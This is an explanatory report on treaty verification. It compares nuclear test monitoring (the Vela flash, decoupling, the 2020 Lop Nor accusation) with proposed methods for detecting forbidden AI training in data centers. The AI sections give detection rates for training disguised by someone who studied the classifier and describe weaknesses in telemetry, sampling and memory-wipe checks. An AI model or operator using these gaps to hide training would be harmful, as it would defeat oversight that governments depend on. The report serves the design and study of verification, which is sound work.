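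On November 4 the CIA released the findings of a panel of four experts, who concluded that the event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the activity at the test site and was not nuclear. They would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) contrasts their caution with the consensus among seismologists in four countries that it was a small earthquake.

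In its statement, the CIA defended the first alert by saying that policymakers expect an answer quickly. Richards and Kim agree that this is difficult, because the best data may arrive days or weeks after an event. The Federation of American Scientists expected the accusation to play a key part in the debate over whether anyone could verify the treaty. Richards and Kim concluded that the monitoring had worked well but that the US government had handled the results badly.

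### The double flash of September 1979

Early on September 22, 1979, Vela 6911, an American satellite launched to detect nuclear explosions above ground, recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that a nuclear fireball in the air produces a double flash because it shines brightly, dims as the shock wave around it becomes opaque, and brightens again when the shock wave cools and turns transparent. The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first. They write that natural processes might match either the brightness or the timing of the flashes, but not both.

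American experts disagreed about what caused the double flash that a Vela satellite recorded. In October 1979, scientists advising the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. A White House panel led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not nuclear. The satellite's two light sensors had given matching readings for the first flash but not for the second, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. It also noted that the Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals.

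Wright and De Geer think this explanation unlikely. Solar panels covered most of the satellite, so debris from a collision would mostly have flown out of the sensors' view. The two sensors' readings also diverged during confirmed explosions, including a French test in 1974, but the panel had excluded that part of the data from its comparison. In the French case, however, the readings diverged only after about a tenth of a second, later than in 1979. Wright and De Geer attribute the difference to the satellite's age, which is plausible but hard to prove.

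The other evidence was poor at first. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) recounts that US Air Force flights found no fallout, and that a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was a false alarm. Later evidence favors a test. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) argues that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep fits the path fallout would have taken. The US Naval Research Laboratory analyzed underwater sounds from that day and traced them to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. The laboratory's full report has never been public.

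The flash, the iodine and the underwater sound are unlikely to point to the same time and region by chance, so a test now looks like the better explanation. It remains unproven, partly because outsiders cannot check the sound data. A similar flash would probably be easier to explain today, because monitors could also check the treaty network's infrasound and radionuclide stations for low-frequency sound and radioactive material from an explosion in the air.

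The government judging the evidence also had a stake in the answer. President Carter wrote in his diary that day that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". Burr and Cohen argue that confirming an Israeli test could have wrecked the peace treaty Carter had just negotiated between Israel and Egypt. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the White House panel's report a "whitewash". Burr and Cohen do not show that politics changed the scientists' conclusions, but the suspicion that it did has lasted for decades.

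### The CTBTO reports and governments judge

The CTBTO gives its member states the recordings, the bulletin and the screening results, and each government decides for itself what happened. The CTBTO does not declare that a country has tested a nuclear weapon.

This division of labor makes sense partly because governments have information that the CTBTO lacks, such as satellite images of a test site. The decision to accuse another state or ask for an inspection is also political rather than scientific. If the CTBTO accuses no one, it should find it easier to keep the trust of rival states, which it needs because they host many of its stations. Because every member gets the same data, governments can also check one another's claims. In 1997 the British, Norwegian and French governments all disagreed with the CIA about where the tremor had been.

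The drawback is that a correct technical result may have little influence. The prototype data center located the event correctly within an hour, yet the United States took more than two months to drop its suspicion. During that time, the center's director lost permission to present the data at an American research meeting. A government with a strong interest in one answer can also choose its own experts and keep their evidence secret, as the United States did with some of the evidence from 1979.

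The arrangement also favors countries with their own seismologists. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the main bulletin but only 15 to the version with harmless events screened out, and the CTBTO's training courses for national experts do not cover how the screening works. Some governments presumably do their own screening. Those that cannot will tend to depend on what a more powerful ally tells them, and a falsely accused state cannot ask the CTBTO for a verdict that would clear it.

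## How would monitors tell forbidden training from permitted computing?

Under MIRI's proposed halt, data centers would keep running AI models, mostly on chips that can also train them. MIRI's *Summary* points out that states would therefore need a way to check owners' claims that they are only running models.

Most false alarms under a test ban come from earthquakes, which vastly outnumber explosions. Under a training halt, false alarms would come mainly from lawful business computing. Since MIRI's draft also permits some training, detecting a training run would not prove a violation, just as detecting a mine blast does not prove a nuclear test.

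Lawful computing also changes much faster than earthquakes do. Seismologists can learn from recordings that are decades old, but AI companies keep changing their software, chips and products, so a check that correctly identifies inference this year may misclassify it next year.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the general method. Monitors first locate the chips and exclude facilities that could not support a large training run. Each remaining data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and monitors confirm as many of the entries as they can. The owner then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are too few for a forbidden run.

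A workload check that is 99% complete could be too weak even for a single large data center. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If monitors confirm 99% of them, 72,000 chip-hours remain, enough for 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at full speed. After four months, the unconfirmed work would total about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Unconfirmed work at other sites would add to that total.

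Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to confirm the entries, including measuring the chips' behavior, restricting communication, re-running some of the work and attaching secure monitoring processors to the chips. They thought engineers could design and test one version of these processors in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that the vast majority of the methods in their report needed years of research first. They also argued that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology.

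### Reading power and chip telemetry

Telemetry is the stream of data that a chip reports about itself, such as its power use, temperature and memory use. Training should be visible in this data. To answer a question, a model processes text in one direction, in a step called a forward pass. In training, the computer also works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each weight. This takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text needs about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

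Rahman and Tajdari ran the largest published test, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded nine telemetry readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with each run using one to eight chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other activities, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised almost half of the training runs as something else. They then tested a statistical classifier on stretches of telemetry, typically 30 seconds long, from runs it had not seen.

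The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the lawful work. On undisguised work, a classifier trained on data from eight of the chip models was right at least 99.4% of the time when tested on the ninth.

Disguised training was harder to detect, depending on what the classifier and the person hiding the training knew about each other:

| Kind of disguised training | Share detected |
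|---|---|
| Disguises the classifier had learned from | 100% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, on average | 95.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises spread over several chips | at least 99.6% |
| Unfamiliar disguises by someone who had studied the classifier | 43–87% |

The result for several chips is encouraging because a large training run needs thousands of them. But nobody has tested the classifier at that scale, and a whole data center may not behave like eight chips in one machine.

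A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would also be a serious problem. In a data center with 10,000 chips doing only lawful work, the classifier would flag about 300 at any moment. Watching for longer would help if the errors were random, but not if one company's inference resembled training, because the classifier would keep flagging it. A stricter standard for raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more real training.

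All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but today the owner of a data center controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari write that a working system would need a secure way to read the chip, signed transmissions, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how monitors could infer how busy a chip is from timing and memory measurements when they can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. These measurements reveal less than a full set of trusted readings would.

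A second experiment, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used power readings from a single chip. A program that had learned only from training runs of Meta's Llama models recognized the training of Alibaba's Qwen models as similar. Inference and the training of an image-recognition model looked clearly different, while BERT, an older language model, was a borderline case. The experiment supports the idea that monitors could use power readings to recognize language-model training, but the abstract gives no error rate.

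In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that monitors would find it difficult to classify computing work from measurements like power use against a determined government. They thought it would be more feasible if monitors had temporary access to a data center's code, which would give them correctly labeled examples of its work to learn from. The 2026 results justify somewhat more optimism, but only if someone builds the secure hardware.

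### Limiting communication between machines

Monitors could also make large-scale training impractical without identifying it. Chips training one model must constantly share their changes to its weights, while machines running ordinary chatbot inference mostly need to receive questions and send back text.

Limiting the speed of the connections between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, could slow training while letting inference continue. During training, racks exchange changes to the model's weights. A set of changes to a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of the cables between racks at about 400 gigabytes a second, enough to send a terabyte in two and a half seconds. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take almost four months. Based on Google's reported traffic, the post estimates that a rack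 doing inference receives only about 20 kilobytes of text a second, which is within that limit.

Scher and Thiergart considered this approach especially promising. In their example, 128 chips keep their fast connections to one another but have only a slow link to everything else. Monitors would need physical access to install and watch the equipment, but would not need to see any code.

A speed limit raises no false alarms in the usual sense, because it treats all data alike. But it slows lawful users who need to move a lot of data, for instance to generate video. It could also fail to stop training, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments could securely install such limits with a year's notice, but there is little evidence on how much a given limit would slow the largest runs.

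### Re-running a random sample

Monitors can also check some of the work by repeating it. The owner declares which model it is running, and devices called network taps record the data passing in and out. Monitors later pick some of the recorded inputs at random, run the declared model on them and compare the outputs with the recorded ones.

The owner must not be able to change the records after learning which ones the monitors want. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire that carries information between the chips and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the data. An auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint.

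Random sampling makes the check affordable. If a share *q* of the recorded work is not what the owner declared, and every mismatch is detectable, the chance of finding at least one in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 1%, 300 samples give a 95% chance of detection. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking inference on networks of computers run by parties that do not trust one another, reports that its checks take about 1% as much computation as the inference itself.

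The formula assumes that honest work always matches, but two honest runs of the same computation can differ slightly. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts that they calculate at the same time, and the order of additions can depend on the chip type, the software and how many customers' requests the machine is handling together.

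These differences are usually too small to matter. But a chatbot chooses each word by comparing the scores of possible words, and when two scores are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the choice. Every later word is then based on different text, so monitors who demanded identical answers would accuse honest operators.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts this unavoidable mismatch at about 1% in current prototypes. Suppose 1% of honest samples fail to match and a violation would raise the figure to 2%. With 300 samples, monitors would expect three mismatches from an honest operator and six from a violator. If they raised an alarm at six or more, they would catch the violator only 56% of the time and accuse an honest operator 8% of the time. With 3,000 samples and an alarm at 45 or more, they would catch about 98% of violators and accuse fewer than 1% of honest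 operators. More samples can make up for some of the noise, but only if monitors know the normal mismatch rate precisely and it stays stable.

Operators can reduce the noise with software that always does the calculations in the same order. DeepSeek has described the loss of speed as minimal, and the American AI company Thinking Machines has put it at 5%. That slowdown seems minor compared with the harm from repeated false accusations.

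Agreeing on the computer that repeats the work is harder. If the owner supplies it, the monitors may distrust its results, and if the monitors supply it, the owner may fear that it will leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart called a data center that both sides trust "a tall order".

### How Plan A combines the checks

Re-running declared work does not show that the chips did nothing else. The AI Futures Project's Plan A therefore combines several checks at declared data centers. Technicians would remove the fast network between racks, then limit and tap the slower network that carries questions and answers. The two governments would approve a list of models and the programs that run them. Monitors would re-run a sample of the recorded traffic on hardware that the checking government trusts. This creates a risk of leaks, which is partly acceptable under Plan A's default version because the two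 countries would share much of their research anyway.

Plan A also includes periodic memory wipes, which would erase anything that undeclared work had left on the machines. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how to prove that a wipe took place. The monitor sends the machine a starting number, and the machine has to use it to calculate enough data to fill its memory. The monitor then asks for the contents of randomly chosen memory locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. The machine can't recalculate the data that quickly, so if its replies are correct, it must have stored the data, leaving no room for anything else.

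Amodo tested the method on Nvidia H200 chips and scaled up the results to estimate times for a newer server unit with GB200 chips. Wiping the unit's working memory would take about 43 minutes, and wiping its disks as well would take over 24 hours. In testing, a one-terabyte disk took 1 hour and 35 minutes because its write speed fell far below the advertised rate. Amodo corrected its first published times, which had left out part of the security requirement.

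*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for memory wipes every few minutes. Even a 43-minute wipe is about ten times too slow for that, and a data center that spent 43 minutes of every hour erasing its memory would do little useful work. Moving the disks out of the racks would remove the longest delay, but the remaining steps would still have to be much faster.

### Cryptographic proofs

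A cryptographic proof could avoid the argument over whose computer to trust. The owner would run an agreed program on private data and publish a mathematical proof that the result is correct. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. According to Lawfare, such techniques could let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets.

The main obstacle is that generating such a proof takes thousands of times as much computing as running the model, and by some measurements over a million times as much. Sampling could help here too. If a proof took a million times as much computing, a data center that set aside a thousandth of its computing for proofs could prove one word in a billion, which the monitors would choose at random. Specialists disagree about whether each proof would also have to cover all the text before the word, which could multiply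 the computing needed by thousands again.

A sound proof should produce practically no false alarms, since it does not depend on interpreting noisy measurements. But design mistakes in proof systems have sometimes let false statements pass, and no one has measured the error rate of such a system in a working AI data center. A proof also covers only the computation it describes, so monitors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

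### Human auditors

Auditors can examine things that no sensor records, such as the purpose of a computation. They could read a data center's logs and code, compare them with its declared work and interview the staff. The United Nations lists human-led audits first among four ways to verify AI, and notes that they require some access and trust. Physical inspections need no new technology. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

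There are no published error rates for auditors who try to distinguish training from inference. They could overlook a violation in millions of lines of code, or mistake unusual but lawful work for a violation. Auditors learn more when they have more access, but owners fear giving them that access. A company that welcomes an outside evaluator it knows might still refuse an inspector from a rival government.

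### The prototypes of 2026

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking outputs by re-running them. Other teams at the firm are working on power analysis and on fingerprinting network traffic. The pilot may show whether the parts work together, but Amodo has not given an error rate for it.

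Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 server racks in a research cluster. A government-funded "red team", whose job is to find weaknesses, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. That independence matters because the companies building these systems hope governments will adopt them.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes a status report by Amodo, which found significant progress on the algorithms for re-running work but very little on almost everything else needed to deploy them. Amodo graded four areas "not on track": the security of the re-running computers, the reporting of results, assurance that the taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Adversarial testing of the re-running method had not begun.

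The field is also small. In May, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together just over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Several checks could probably work in a demonstration soon, but none is ready to settle a dispute between hostile governments.

### Is it enough to check for inference only?

Some researchers want to start with a simpler rule, under which declared data centers may run finished models but not train any. Monitors could approve a fixed list of models and check that the chips ran nothing else, without having to measure the size of each training run or decide whether it was lawful. The small training runs that MIRI's draft permits could take place in separate facilities with closer supervision. Supporters think governments could adopt these checks first and learn to verify training later. *Notes on software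 based compute usage verification* suggests that the checks might also reduce the political will needed for a pause, though its author has doubts about how strong the case is for working on the problem.

Critics object that this relies too heavily on one technique. If governments built an agreement around inference-only checks and the checks failed, they might have no alternative ready. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which gives a first outline of a complete system, also doubts that checking the division between training and inference is enough. In response, Amodo proposes layering the checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. That reduces the risk of relying on a single method, provided that governments fund the other layers too.

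Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from permitted uses, because the model's attempts at tasks are inference and can take up most of the computing. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a company may use inference to serve customers or as part of a more complex training program inside the laboratory. Monitors could therefore correctly identify a data center's work as inference and still miss its contribution to training.

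*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes from this that the current prototypes would probably be ineffective, because much of reinforcement learning needs little communication between machines. According to the paper, any one of three improvements would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible: accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory, wiping the memory every few minutes, or reducing the unexplained part of the output below 0.01%. Today's re-running methods leave a mismatch of about 1%, so they would have to become 100 times more precise to reach the 0.01% target.

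In a later edit, the author was more hopeful, judging that re-running outputs and accounting for memory were probably workable at short notice. The author estimates that developers would need at least a year to adapt their training methods to any of the three improvements, unless AI systems were doing much of the research. Governments could use that year to install more secure monitoring hardware. By late 2026, however, AI was already doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, so governments might have less than a year.

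## Can a nuclear test be hidden by decoupling?

A country can make a nuclear test look much smaller than it is by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the ground less. In the most effective case on record, the explosion looked about 70 times smaller. But a government could not know beforehand how well decoupling would work, and leaking gas or visible digging could reveal the test. Decoupling also makes accusations harder to judge, because a muffled explosion can look like a small earthquake. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having hidden a test this way in June 2020, and the public evidence is too weak to show whether it did.

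### Why a cavity weakens the signal

In an ordinary underground test, the device is in close contact with the rock. The explosion vaporizes the nearest rock, crushes the rock farther out and permanently pushes all of it outward, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so it presses on them much less. If the pressure is low enough, the rock springs back instead of breaking, and the seismic waves are far weaker. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, compares the effect to a stealth aircraft, which looks smaller on radar than it is (NNSA, 2026).

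The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield of an explosion in contact with the rock that would produce the same tremor. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a factor of *D* lowers the magnitude by about log<sub>10</sub> *D*. In hard rock that carries waves well, a 300-tonne explosion would normally produce a tremor of about magnitude 3.9. A decoupling factor of 30 would reduce this to about 2.5, the magnitude normally produced by a 10-tonne explosion.

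A cavity muffles an explosion's slow vibrations more than its fast ones. Fast vibrations fade over shorter distances, so stations in the same region have the best chance of detecting a decoupled test. Kitov writes that the treaty's seismic network relies on these high-frequency regional waves to detect the smallest events, including explosions in cavities.

### The "big hole" in the Geneva talks

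Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, raised the idea of decoupling early in 1959. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were then negotiating a complete test ban in Geneva. The previous summer, experts from both sides of the Cold War had agreed on a design for a network of about 180 monitoring posts, which they thought could usually identify underground explosions down to five kilotons. Latter's group calculated that setting off an explosion inside a large enough salt cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of 300 or more. If the group was right, an explosion far larger than five kilotons could produce a signal too weak for the network to identify reliably.

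Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, explained the theory to the Soviet delegation in late 1959. He later wrote that this had embarrassed him because it implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a massive scale. That winter, American scientists set off small chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine and confirmed that a cavity weakens the signal.

Decoupling was one of several obstacles to a complete ban. New seismic data from American tests suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In February 1960 President Eisenhower proposed a treaty that would permit underground explosions below seismic magnitude 4.75. The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests. It is hard to say how much decoupling contributed to this, but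 it gave opponents of a complete ban an argument that could be properly checked only by setting off a nuclear explosion in a cavity.

### Salmon, Sterling and the Soviet test of 1976

The United States tested decoupling in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. On October 22, 1964, it set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton explosion in close contact with the salt. On December 3, 1966, it set off Sterling, a 380-tonne explosion, in the cavity Salmon had left. Because both explosions took place at the same spot, their waves passed through the same rock to reach any given seismometer, which made the comparison unusually clean.

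Salmon was about 14 times as powerful as Sterling, so its waves should have been roughly 14 times as strong. After allowing for that difference, seismologists found that the cavity had weakened Sterling's signal by a further factor of about 70, making it look like a five-to-six-tonne explosion. Decoupling worked, but the measured factor was less than a quarter of the one Latter's group had calculated.

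The Soviet Union tried a larger explosion on March 29, 1976, at Azgir in what is now Kazakhstan. It set off a device of roughly 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity left by an earlier, much bigger nuclear explosion. The device was too powerful for the cavity to muffle fully, so the test was only partly decoupled, and its seismic signal was reduced far less than Sterling's. Kitov writes that the cavity hid the explosion from seismic observers outside the Soviet Union. But published estimates put its magnitude at about 4, and the present network would very probably detect a tremor of that size in that region.

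Decoupling works best in salt. In other rock, it would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of only 20 to 40, according to a 2012 finding by the US National Research Council reported in Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). That range is less certain than the figure for salt, since both Sterling and the Azgir test took place in salt. The difference between salt and other rock matters for judging the accusation against China, which carried out its known underground tests at Lop Nor in granite and other rock.

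### Why a cheat could not be confident

A government planning a hidden test would need to know the decoupling factor in advance. The council thought the government could not know it, and called the uncertainty "a difficult technical challenge". If the government counted on a factor of 40 and got 20, the tremor would look twice as large as planned. The government could learn the true factor by experimenting, but every experiment would be another chance to get caught.

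The yield can also be a surprise, especially with a new weapon design. Rodgers and Bermudez give two American examples in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Castle Bravo, a 1954 test, released 15 megatons when its designers expected six. Coulomb-C, a 1957 experiment meant to check that a weapon was safe, unexpectedly released the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT. If this happened inside a cavity, the explosion would be larger than planned, and the cavity could also muffle it less effectively.

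Radioactive gas could also expose a decoupled test. Kitov points out that material from the explosion can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, so a test that seismometers miss is "easily detected" by other means. "Easily" is probably too strong, because the gas would have to reach a sampling station before it decayed or became too thin to measure, and analysts would then have to distinguish it from the xenon that medical-isotope plants release. But a government could not be sure that the gas would stay underground, or that the wind would carry it away from the stations.

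Digging a large cavity also produces a lot of broken rock, which may be visible in satellite images. The council cited visible excavation as one reason an evader could not be confident of hiding a test. But excavation alone is weak evidence of a test. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, satellite images show new roads, tunnels and explosives stores at Lop Nor, but also similar construction at the American and Russian test sites. All three countries can use such tunnels for experiments that the treaty permits.

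These risks add up because an evader has to avoid all of them in every test. They also grow with the size of the explosion, so they should deter a test of several kilotons much more than one of a few hundred tonnes. The council's confidence about concealed tests applied to yields above a kiloton, but the accusation against China concerns a much smaller explosion.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

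American scientists are still working on how to detect decoupled explosions. On September 30, 2026, NNSA announced that it had set off chemical explosives that day in a tunnel at its Nevada test site, mainly to improve detection of decoupled tests. It also used radioactive tracers, which scientists can sample to track how material from an explosion spreads.

Instruments in the area recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals, traces of gas and the weather. NNSA will use the data to check its models of underground explosions. Because the explosion's size and location are known, scientists know what caused the signals, which they do not in the dispute with China. However, chemical explosives cannot reproduce everything about a nuclear blast, and NNSA has published no results. Its announcement also treated China's use of decoupling in 2020 as an established fact, but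 the experiment could not show that China had used it.

### The accusation against China

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020. The official text, DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, adds that China had prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling to hide its activities. DiNanno gave no seismic data. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the test-ban treaty. A 2019 US report had expressed only "concerns".

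China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The timing gave that argument some support. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement immediately before accusing China. The accusation may still be true, but the possible political motive is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

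On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented some evidence at the Hudson Institute. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from the Lop Nor test site, about 720 km away. Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him saying that the data fit neither mining blasts nor an earthquake, and that the cause was almost certainly "a singular explosion". He would not say how large he thought it was. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that he also declined to tell a reporter whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

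The 2020 tremor was much smaller than those from China's earlier tests. Ten documented tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), and the smallest shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

### What the seismic record can show

The CTBTO made two statements that seem at first to conflict. On February 6 it said its network had recorded nothing that looked like a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that conclusion. Eleven days later it reported the two very small events, 12 seconds apart, whose cause it could not determine.

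Both statements can be true. The network can identify nuclear explosions only above about 500 tonnes, and the two events were far smaller, so it could not have identified them as a nuclear test. But the earlier statement was easy to misread as evidence that nothing had happened. Rodgers and Bermudez quoted it to support their own finding of no signs of a test. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) calls the change unexplained and suggests that the organization and the US government may have been in contact between the two statements.

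The location is also in dispute. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, while the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes that the CTBTO's coordinates for both events are more than 100 km away from it. Those coordinates are uncertain because, according to Osugi, only the station in Kazakhstan detected the events. With one station, analysts have to estimate the direction the waves came from and how far they travelled. At 720 km, a five-degree error in direction would shift the location by about 60 km. The coordinates therefore count against Yeaw's claim but do not refute it.

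NORSAR also found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at the time Yeaw gave. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when there is only one good station, and that the location "cannot be tightly constrained". It concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place". Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, told NPR that the signal was weak and might have been natural.

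NORSAR's finding is the most useful independent check on the American argument. It supports Yeaw's claim that the waves look like those from an explosion, but not his claim that they could hardly have come from anything else. A single station can record a misleading ratio because an earthquake sends out more shear waves in some directions than in others. Several stations around the source would usually reveal this, but none were close enough for an event this small.

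SWP's report suggests that an explosion in a cavity caused the first signal and that the cavity's collapse caused the second, 12 seconds later. That could happen, but the CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 km apart. If those estimates are even roughly right, a collapse cannot explain the second event. If they are too uncertain to rule out a collapse, they are also too uncertain to show that either event took place under the test site, as SWP assumes. Yeaw spoke of only one explosion.

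### How large would the explosion have been?

Nobody can work out the yield without first assuming that the event was an explosion and then deciding whether a cavity muffled it. Osugi cites NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes for an explosion in contact with the rock, and SWP gives the State Department's as 10 tonnes. The National Research Council's two formulas give 20 and 50 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, though they may not suit a tremor this small that only one station measured. Multiplying these estimates by the council's factors for hard rock gives a very wide range:

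| Basis of the estimate | Yield without decoupling | Yield with a factor of 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| NORSAR | 3–15 tonnes | 60–600 tonnes |
| US State Department | 10 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes |
| National Research Council's formulas | 20–50 tonnes | 400–2,000 tonnes |

Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nor as built into a salt lake and therefore suited to decoupling. If a test had taken place in salt, decoupling could have reduced its seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. Liang describes granite and other rock at the site, which fits China's earlier tests better, but the exact location of the alleged explosion is unknown.

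SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular. That estimate depends on assuming that the explosion was decoupled, and the main reason to assume so is the belief that it was a secret nuclear test. Without that assumption, the yield estimated from the tremor is about 10 tonnes, which chemical explosives could produce.

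How much China could have gained from the alleged test also depends on its size. In Liang's summary, the council found that tests below 100 tonnes could help a country check the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield ones. With tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton, it could pursue better designs and test compact weapons. The seismic estimates cover both ranges, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the alleged test was a safety check or a step toward a new weapon.

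### Satellite pictures, missing gas and a search for other tremors

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nor's northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020. They saw no significant changes, including at a tunnel where analysts have since noticed a lot of activity. They call the result inconclusive. A test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in that tunnel without leaving marks visible from above. Equipment could also have come and gone in the three months between the images.

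They also searched public earthquake catalogs and found no event at the site that day. The US Geological Survey had listed a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away at 6:38 p.m. local time. This appears to be the event Kitov found in the CTBTO's bulletin at 10:38 GMT, which is 6:38 p.m. in Beijing. It happened 80 minutes after the disputed signals, and neither study considers it a likely test. The absence of smaller events from the catalogs is weak evidence that none occurred, since Kitov estimates that even the CTBTO's bulletin is complete for this region only down to about magnitude 4.

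Kitov tried to fill that gap by waveform matching. He used 76 past events from the region as templates and searched the recordings from June 21 to 23, because the news reports he relied on left the date's time zone unclear. Of the 30 small events he found, 12 were on June 22. He does not single out the signals at 09:18 or say what caused them.

His result shows how many small tremors the routine bulletin leaves out, but it cannot rule out a test. The method needs a template from nearly the same spot. Kitov's templates came from a bulletin covering the years since 2003, after China's last announced test, so presumably none was a known nuclear explosion at Lop Nor. A 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Liang, suggests that recordings of past tests could reveal new ones at the same site down to a few tonnes or less, but Kitov's search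 did not try that.

Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material from the event. Such material would have been the best evidence of a nuclear explosion, but its absence is only weak evidence against one, because a small test might leak little or nothing. Even firm proof of an explosion would not establish that China broke the treaty. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, points out that China might have set off a large amount of conventional explosives, or done an experiment with nuclear material that involved no chain reaction. The treaty permits both.

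### A dispute that nobody could settle

The United States may well have better evidence than it has published. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites a Washington Post report of March 9 that American intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. PISM infers that the agencies are confident, because members of Congress with access to secret intelligence have not disputed their conclusions. This is weak support, since agencies can be confident and wrong, as the CIA was about the Kara Sea tremor in 1997.

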